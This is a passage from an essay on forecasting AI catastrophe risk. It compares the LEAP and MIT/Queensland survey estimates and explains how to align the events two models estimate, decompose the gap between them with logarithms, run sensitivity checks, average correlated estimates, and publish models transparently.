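The authors graded their own work, and the story differs from the timelines model, whose median dates were mostly later. Even after a slow year, the AI Futures Project had by April moved its forecasts for the Automated Coder earlier again because of new data. One year of results can show that a forecast was too fast or too slow for that year, but it can't settle the dispute between titotal and the authors over the shape of the curve.

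It will soon be possible to check more forecasts. Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI were nearly $21 billion in 2025, and LEAP's median specialist expects $25 billion in 2026 if AI progresses slowly and $31 billion if it progresses rapidly. Harford suggests that we might learn something about larger losses from smaller ones, which people can observe. This could help to check models of bounded harms, such as SaferAI's. It is less useful for existential risk, because an AI takeover may not be a larger version of smaller AI harms in the way that a large asteroid is a larger version of a small one.

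Checking a forecast also requires a precise definition. LEAP asked when the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds. Shortly after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, but this didn't count because the company had already released them. Narayanan and Kapoor give a more serious example. Forecasters on Metaculus gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, but the question defined parity by performance in graduate exams. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the 96% but thought it was of little use for predicting whether AI would replace workers, let alone threaten humanity.

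### Whether governments estimate the risk anyway

Modellers can reply that a government has to estimate the risk whether or not it writes down a number. The *AI 2027* team made a similar argument about people choosing a career. Wisakanto and colleagues complain that current methods of assessing AI already rely on "undocumented assumptions" about which risks matter most. A published model would at least let people criticise them.

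The reply is partly right. Suppose a safety measure costs $20 billion and would cut the chance of a catastrophe by a tenth, and that the catastrophe would cost $100 trillion (all the numbers are invented). If *p* is the chance of a catastrophe without the measure, it is worth buying when

0.1 × *p* × $100 trillion > $20 billion,

which means when *p* is above 0.2%. A government that rejects the measure might think the risk is lower than that. But it might also doubt that the measure works, have a better use for the money or believe that it has no right to impose the cost. Its decision doesn't reveal a particular estimate of the risk.

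The same calculation shows when a rough estimate is good enough. At $20 billion, the tournament's median superforecaster estimate (0.38%) and median specialist estimate (3%) would both justify the measure. At $200 billion, the threshold rises to 2%, and only the specialist estimate would justify it. A government could reasonably use such estimates in the first case if it finds that nearly every defensible input leads to the same decision. In the second case, the decision depends on which group it believes, and no record of past catastrophes can help it choose.

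Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that suit a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. One reader asked why governments shouldn't also check that their policies work if the risk is high. The reader also noticed that Narayanan and Kapoor say restrictions on AI development would probably increase the risk. That is also a claim about probabilities, and they give no model for it in the essay, which lends some support to the modellers' case.

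Even an accurate estimate may not help policymakers. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself optimistic about technology because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would call a figure optimistic only if it were about a thousand times lower. Harford describes a mainframe manufacturer whose planners carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but didn't consider that people would get it from laptops and games consoles. A government that knew the risk from AI was exactly 10% would still need to know whether to prepare for a rogue system, a coup or an engineered disease. A model that separates these risks is more useful for that than a single number.

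Officials also need to know how much their policy would change the risk, and another reader of the essay doubted that they can learn this from p(doom). For an asteroid, officials can estimate the danger if nobody acts and then subtract the effect of deflecting it. For climate change, they can imagine a world where nobody tries to cut emissions. AI has no such baseline, because companies already make their systems more controllable as part of building products that people will buy. Carlsmith's six premises don't include a setting for government action, so an official who wants to know what a licensing law would achieve has to guess which premises it would change, and by how much.

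## How to compare two models of the same question

Two estimates of the risk of an AI catastrophe available in 2026 seem to contradict each other. Specialists on LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, put the chance at 0.3% by 2030. But the June survey of 272 specialists by MIT and the University of Queensland put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 above 10% for each of 18 AI risks, out of 24. The highest estimate was 21.5%, more than 70 times LEAP's figure (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*).

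Neither number comes from a runnable model, but as with two models, the reader first has to find out whether both groups answered the same question.

### Align the event, the period and the conditions

| | LEAP | MIT and Queensland survey |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a catastrophe | AI causes the death of more than 10% of the people alive, within five years | More than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm of another kind |
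| What the figure covers | AI catastrophes of every kind | One of 24 risks at a time |
| Period | By 2030 | Five years to September 2030 |
| Assumption about policy | None | Nobody adds safeguards specific to AI |
| Date of the survey | May and June 2026 | September to November 2025 |
| What each person entered | A probability | 100 points, spread over five levels of harm |
| Figure reported | Median | Mean |

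The biggest difference is the event being estimated. LEAP's catastrophe would kill about 800 million people. The other survey's could kill a million people or none, because MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* lists ten areas of harm, including financial loss, privacy and democratic norms. One of its 24 risks is growing inequality and unemployment, which could easily cost $100 billion without killing a million people. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) nevertheless presented the highest results as roughly a 20% chance that AI would acquire dangerous abilities with weapons or do harm that "could kill millions". A reader who saw only that sentence could not reconcile it with 0.3%.

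LEAP also asked about a smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The specialists' median estimates were a 62% chance that this happens by 2050 and, if it does, a 25% chance that it happens by 2031. Multiplying the two gives about a 16% chance by 2031, roughly fifty times the 0.3%. The other survey's estimates for its five most severe risks range from 12.8% to 21.5%, so most of the contradiction disappears when the events are similar. The match is rough because 50 deaths is a much lower bar than a million, and the product of two medians isn't necessarily the median of the product.

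LEAP also applied the money threshold to a single event, while the MIT and Queensland experts judged harm over five years, and some of them may have added up many small losses. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median LEAP specialist expects cybercrime losses reported to the FBI to reach $25 billion in 2026 and $35 billion in 2028, even if AI progresses slowly. On that path, the running total passes $100 billion during 2029, in one country and without any single disaster. AI would cause only part of this, but an expert who adds up losses this way will reach the threshold far more easily.

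Two authors can use the same words for different events. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study of worried and sceptical forecasters, an existential catastrophe meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. One reader thought this definition covered only about a quarter of the catastrophes they expected from an AI takeover, because the AIs would probably keep some humans alive and the economy would boom. Carlsmith counts such a takeover if humans lose power permanently. Switching to his definition would probably raise the worried group's 20%, while moving the deadline from 2100 to his 2070 would lower it.

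The next thing to compare is the conditions each estimate assumes, since these can affect it heavily. The MIT and Queensland figures assume no new safeguards. When the same experts assumed that companies and governments would take practical, cost-effective measures, the 21.5% fell to 12%. LEAP's 0.3% is not conditional on either assumption, so its specialists had to allow for whatever they expected governments to do.

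LEAP has separate estimates for slow and rapid AI progress, 0.08% and 1% by 2030. The panel's scenario forecasts aren't the probabilities a reader would need to combine them. As a commenter on *Introducing LEAP* noticed, the panel was asked what percentage of its members would choose each scenario in December 2030 as the best match for reality. Someone who is sure that 30% will choose slow progress and 70% something faster would answer 30% for slow progress, though she thinks it has no chance of being the most popular choice. Her answer looks like a probability in a chart, so it helps to read the exact question.

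### Compare the people and the question format

Both surveys asked specialists, so the choice of people probably explains less of the difference than the choice of event. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy. The MIT and Queensland team invited experts directly, asked them to nominate colleagues and let people nominate themselves. Each person rated only the risks they knew about, so 34 to 163 people rated each risk. Saeri and colleagues warn that people may be especially worried about the risks in their own field.

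The format may matter more. An expert with no idea how bad a risk is might spread the 100 points evenly over the five levels, which puts 20% on "catastrophic". With four levels it would have been 25%. The highest results are close enough to 20% to suggest that the experts did this, though nobody has shown it. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its surveys of AI researchers says that answers in earlier rounds were sensitive to framing, so AI Impacts asks similar questions in several ways. Asking some of the MIT and Queensland experts directly for the chance of a catastrophe would show how much the five levels affected their answers.

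The comparison also depends on which average each model uses. If eight of ten experts give a risk 2% and the other two give it 60% (invented numbers), the median is 2% and the mean is 13.6%. Saeri and colleagues report that their experts disagreed sharply about how much probability to put on catastrophe, so the medians could be well below the means. They have published the data, so anyone who wants to compare medians with medians can calculate them.

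The two surveys may disagree, but this comparison doesn't establish that they do. Finding out would require both groups to answer the same question in the same form.

### Put one model's inputs into the other

Once two models answer the same question, the reader can separate disagreement about inputs from disagreement about structure by swapping their inputs. In an example with invented numbers, Anna uses the two-premise model with its original inputs, 0.5 for somebody building the powerful system and 0.2 for a catastrophe if they do. Ben enters 0.8 and 0.3 for the same two inputs. He also includes a 0.1 chance that weaker systems cause a catastrophe if nobody builds the powerful one. Anna's model has no input for that chance, so Ben asks for her estimate, and she agrees with his 0.1.

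| | Anna's inputs | Ben's inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Anna's structure | 10% | 24% |
| Ben's structure | 15% | 26% |

Anna's published answer is 10% and Ben's is 26%. Switching from her inputs to his raises the answer by 14 percentage points in her structure and 11 in his, an average of 12.5. Switching from her structure to his raises it by 5 points with her inputs and 2 with his, an average of 3.5. The two averages add up to the 16-point gap, most of which comes from the inputs. Anna and Ben should therefore discuss the inputs first, though Anna may also want to add the weaker systems to her model.

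FutureSearch's forecasters kept the structure of the second AI 2027 method and changed only the inputs, which moved its forecast from December 2028 to 2032. Froolow's race model instead keeps steps much like Carlsmith's and changes how they combine.

Some models have no inputs in common. For example, a reader can't enter Carlsmith's six premises into Wildeford's list of thirteen scenarios. To compare the two, the reader has to look for a quantity that both models imply, such as the chance that people build very capable AI by a given date.

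### Divide the gap with logarithms

When both models multiply the same premises, the reader can divide the gap between them exactly. Write *a₁*, *a₂* and so on for one person's probabilities, *b₁*, *b₂* and so on for the other's, and *A* and *B* for the two products. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums:

ln(*B* ÷ *A*) = ln(*b₁* ÷ *a₁*) + ln(*b₂* ÷ *a₂*) + …

Each premise's share of the gap is its term divided by the total. The table compares Carlsmith's 2021 values with those of a hypothetical, more worried reader.

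| Premise | Carlsmith | Reader | Reader ÷ Carlsmith | Logarithm | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 0.65 | 0.90 | 1.38 | 0.325 | 20% |
| Incentives | 0.80 | 0.90 | 1.13 | 0.118 | 7% |
| Alignment difficulty | 0.40 | 0.70 | 1.75 | 0.560 | 35% |
| High-impact failures | 0.65 | 0.80 | 1.23 | 0.208 | 13% |
| Disempowerment | 0.40 | 0.60 | 1.50 | 0.405 | 25% |
| Catastrophe | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0 | 0% |
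| **Product** | **5.1%** | **25.9%** | **5.03** | **1.616** | **100%** |

The reader's total is five times Carlsmith's, and alignment difficulty and disempowerment account for 60% of the gap. If the two have limited time to talk, they should discuss those two premises and skip the last one.

Percentage points are less useful because they depend on the order in which the premises change. Changing Carlsmith's value for alignment difficulty to the reader's 0.7 adds about 4 points to the total if it is the first change (5.1% to 9.0%) and 11 points if it is the last (14.8% to 25.9%). In both cases it multiplies the total by 1.75, and the logarithm measures that factor.

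A share can also be negative. The superforecasters' medians for the same premises multiply to 0.2%. Disempowerment accounts for 65% of the gap between that product and Carlsmith's 5.1%, high-impact failures for 30% and the catastrophe premise for 27%. That is already 122%. The other three premises account for −22%, because the superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about all of them and so narrowed the gap. (This divides the product of their medians. The total they gave directly was 1%, and no method can divide that among the premises without knowing how they arrived at it.)

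The method fails if anybody gives a premise a probability of zero, because zero has no logarithm. It also doesn't suit a list of scenarios, where the differences add up in percentage points. For any other structure, a computer can change the inputs in every possible order and average each input's effect across those orders, as we did for two changes in the example of Anna and Ben. Game theorists call the result the Shapley value. Six inputs can change in 720 orders, but the model only has to run 64 times, once for each combination of old and new values.

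### Vary the inputs singly and together

The logarithms account for the gap between two particular sets of inputs. A sensitivity analysis shows how the result would change with other inputs, for example if both people are wrong about a premise they agree on.

To find which premise most affects a model's estimate, the reader should move each one across the range that its author finds plausible. If the author would accept anything from 0.1 to 0.8 for alignment difficulty, but only 0.9 to 1 for the last premise, then alignment difficulty contributes far more of the uncertainty. A common alternative is to raise each input by 10% and see which one moves the output most, but this can't distinguish between premises that are multiplied together, because raising any of them by 10% raises the product by exactly 10%.

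Changing one input at a time can also make a model look more stable than it is. If Carlsmith adopted the reader's values one at a time, restoring his own after each change, the increases would add up to about 10 percentage points. Adopting them all at once would add nearly 21. The effect is stronger in a model with backup safeguards. If a catastrophe requires two independent safeguards to fail, and each has a 5% chance of failing (again invented), the risk is 0.25%. If one safeguard actually has a 50% chance of failing, the risk is still only 2.5%, but if both do, it is 25%. Testing the safeguards separately would miss the 25% risk, and a single cause such as careless management could weaken both.

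### Check the code, then run it on the past

Reading the descriptions of two models isn't enough to compare them, because a model's code may not match its description. The outside check of AI 2027 found a formula in the code that its author hadn't intended and a curve in the write-up that the simulation never used.

Some tests need little skill with code. A reader can replace every distribution with a single number, calculate the answer by hand from the written description, and check that the program gives the same answer. If the model treats a premise as necessary, setting that premise's probability to zero should make the risk zero too. If the model lists every possible outcome, their probabilities should add up to 100%. Running an unchanged model twice can show how its result varies by chance. With 5,000 simulated runs, a risk of 10% typically varies by about 0.4 percentage points, so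 a difference of that size between two models may be due to chance.

Readers can then test a model that passes on years whose results are already known. Both models should start from the same past date, say January 2024, and use only what people knew then. It is easy to break the second requirement by accident, because a forecaster who chooses a doubling time today has already seen what happened in 2025. If one model fits those years much better, that counts in its favour, but if both fit, as titotal's two curves did, readers can't use past results to choose between them.

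Only some parts of a catastrophe model can be tested this way. Its author could use events since the model came out to check a premise about how quickly AI companies release risky systems or how governments respond to accidents. But a good result for one premise is little evidence for the others.

### Ask what would move each model

An observation helps a reader choose between two models only if the models give it different probabilities. Suppose one model puts the risk of catastrophe at 26% and the other at 5%, and a reader finds them equally believable. If the first gave an 80% chance to some event next year and the second gave it 20%, seeing the event would make the first model four times as believable as the second. The reader's estimate, an average of the two models' figures weighted by how believable each model is, would rise from 15.5% to 21.8%. If both models had given the event a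 50% chance, the estimate would stay at 15.5%, however alarming the event was.

The next few years may do little to show which of the two surveys is more accurate. LEAP's answers imply about an 84% chance of reaching 2031 without an AI-driven event that costs $100 billion or kills 50 people. In the survey by Saeri and colleagues, the most severe risk alone leaves a 78.5% chance of reaching September 2030 without a catastrophe. A period without a catastrophe would be strong evidence against the higher risk estimates only if the 24 risks are largely independent, and Saeri and colleagues didn't ask their experts whether they are.

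Authors can make this step much easier by naming in advance an event that would change the value they give a particular premise, and saying what the new value would be. If neither author can think of such an event, readers can expect the disagreement to last.

### When an average helps

A reader who can't choose between two models can average them. This works best when the models cover the same event and have different errors, which partly cancel out. LEAP's 0.3% and the other survey's 21.5% are for different events, so their average, 10.9%, isn't an estimate of the probability of either one.

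Shared mistakes don't cancel. If *n* estimates have equally large typical errors and each pair of errors has a correlation of *r*, the typical error of their average is

√(*r* + (1 − *r*) ÷ *n*)

times that of a single estimate. With four independent estimates this is one-half. With a correlation of 0.8 it is 0.92, so three additional estimates remove only 8% of the error, and no number of them could remove more than about 11%.

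The correlation may well be high for the AIRO dashboard. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, its launch forecasts were the medians of forecasts from GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 Pro, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. OpenAI made the first two and Anthropic the other two, and all four were trained on much the same writing about AI. Their median for a catastrophe by 2030 was 0.47%, close to LEAP's 0.3%. But the language models search the web before they answer, and LEAP's results are on the web, so the agreement may not be independent confirmation.

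Climate scientists have the same problem. Several of their models share code, so twenty models provide fewer than twenty independent estimates. In its 2021 report, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change used observed warming and other evidence to narrow the range of the newest models' global temperature projections, rather than simply averaging them, because some models warmed faster than other evidence supported. AI risk modellers can do this for arrival dates, but they have no observed catastrophes to help them correct their other estimates.

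Before averaging models, a reader should check which assumptions they share. Three versions of Carlsmith's argument with different inputs all leave out the same scenarios. Pairing one version with a list of what must go right would be better, even though their answers will probably be further apart.

### What an author should publish

Nobody can carry out these steps on a model whose author has published only a result and a few sliders. Health economists faced this problem earlier, because governments use their models to decide which treatments to pay for. In 2012, a task force of two of the field's professional societies recommended that modellers write two descriptions, one that any interested reader can follow and one detailed enough for an expert to rebuild the model. Authors who follow the field's 28-item checklist, the Consolidated Health Economic Evaluation Reporting Standards 2022,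 report every input with its range and source, explain why they chose their kind of model, and say whether and where the public can get it.

At a series of meetings called the Mount Hood Challenge, teams of diabetes modellers run the same imaginary patients through their own models. In 2016 they tried to reproduce published studies, found that the papers left out information the teams needed, and drew up a checklist of inputs for diabetes models. Climate scientists agree on the test cases before they start. In the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project, each team simulates the climate since 1850, the climate if carbon dioxide rises steadily by 1% a year, and the climate if it suddenly quadruples, then publishes the results in a common format.

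AI risk modellers have no shared list of cases to report, but a few would be easy to agree on. Every author could report the risk if powerful AI arrives in 2030 and if it arrives in 2045, each with and without new safeguards. Readers could then compare two models at four points instead of one, and quickly see whether the models differ on timing, policy or something else.

Along with those cases, an author would need to publish:

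- the event, deadline and conditions, worded so that a stranger could later decide whether the event had happened;
- every input with its plausible range, and whether it comes from data, from a survey or from the author's own judgement;
- the formulas in plain text, and the exact version of the code that produced the published result;
- each expert's answers, without names, if the inputs come from a survey;
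- any adjustment made after the model ran, with the reason for it;
- the events that would change an input, and the new value;
- who paid for the work, and what they could influence.

The MIT and Queensland team already does much of this. It has made its data public, explained how the severity scale changed after a pilot test, and named the Commonwealth Bank of Australia as a funder that reviewed the design but didn't influence the analysis. The individual answers are especially valuable. Murphy and colleagues found that disagreement between experts accounts for about half of the variation in LEAP's forecasts, and a median alone doesn't show that disagreement.

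The whole list fits on two pages for a model that multiplies the probabilities of six premises, but it could take weeks to write for a simulator with dozens of inputs. The simulator's author is best placed to write it, because they still remember which numbers came from data and which were guesses.
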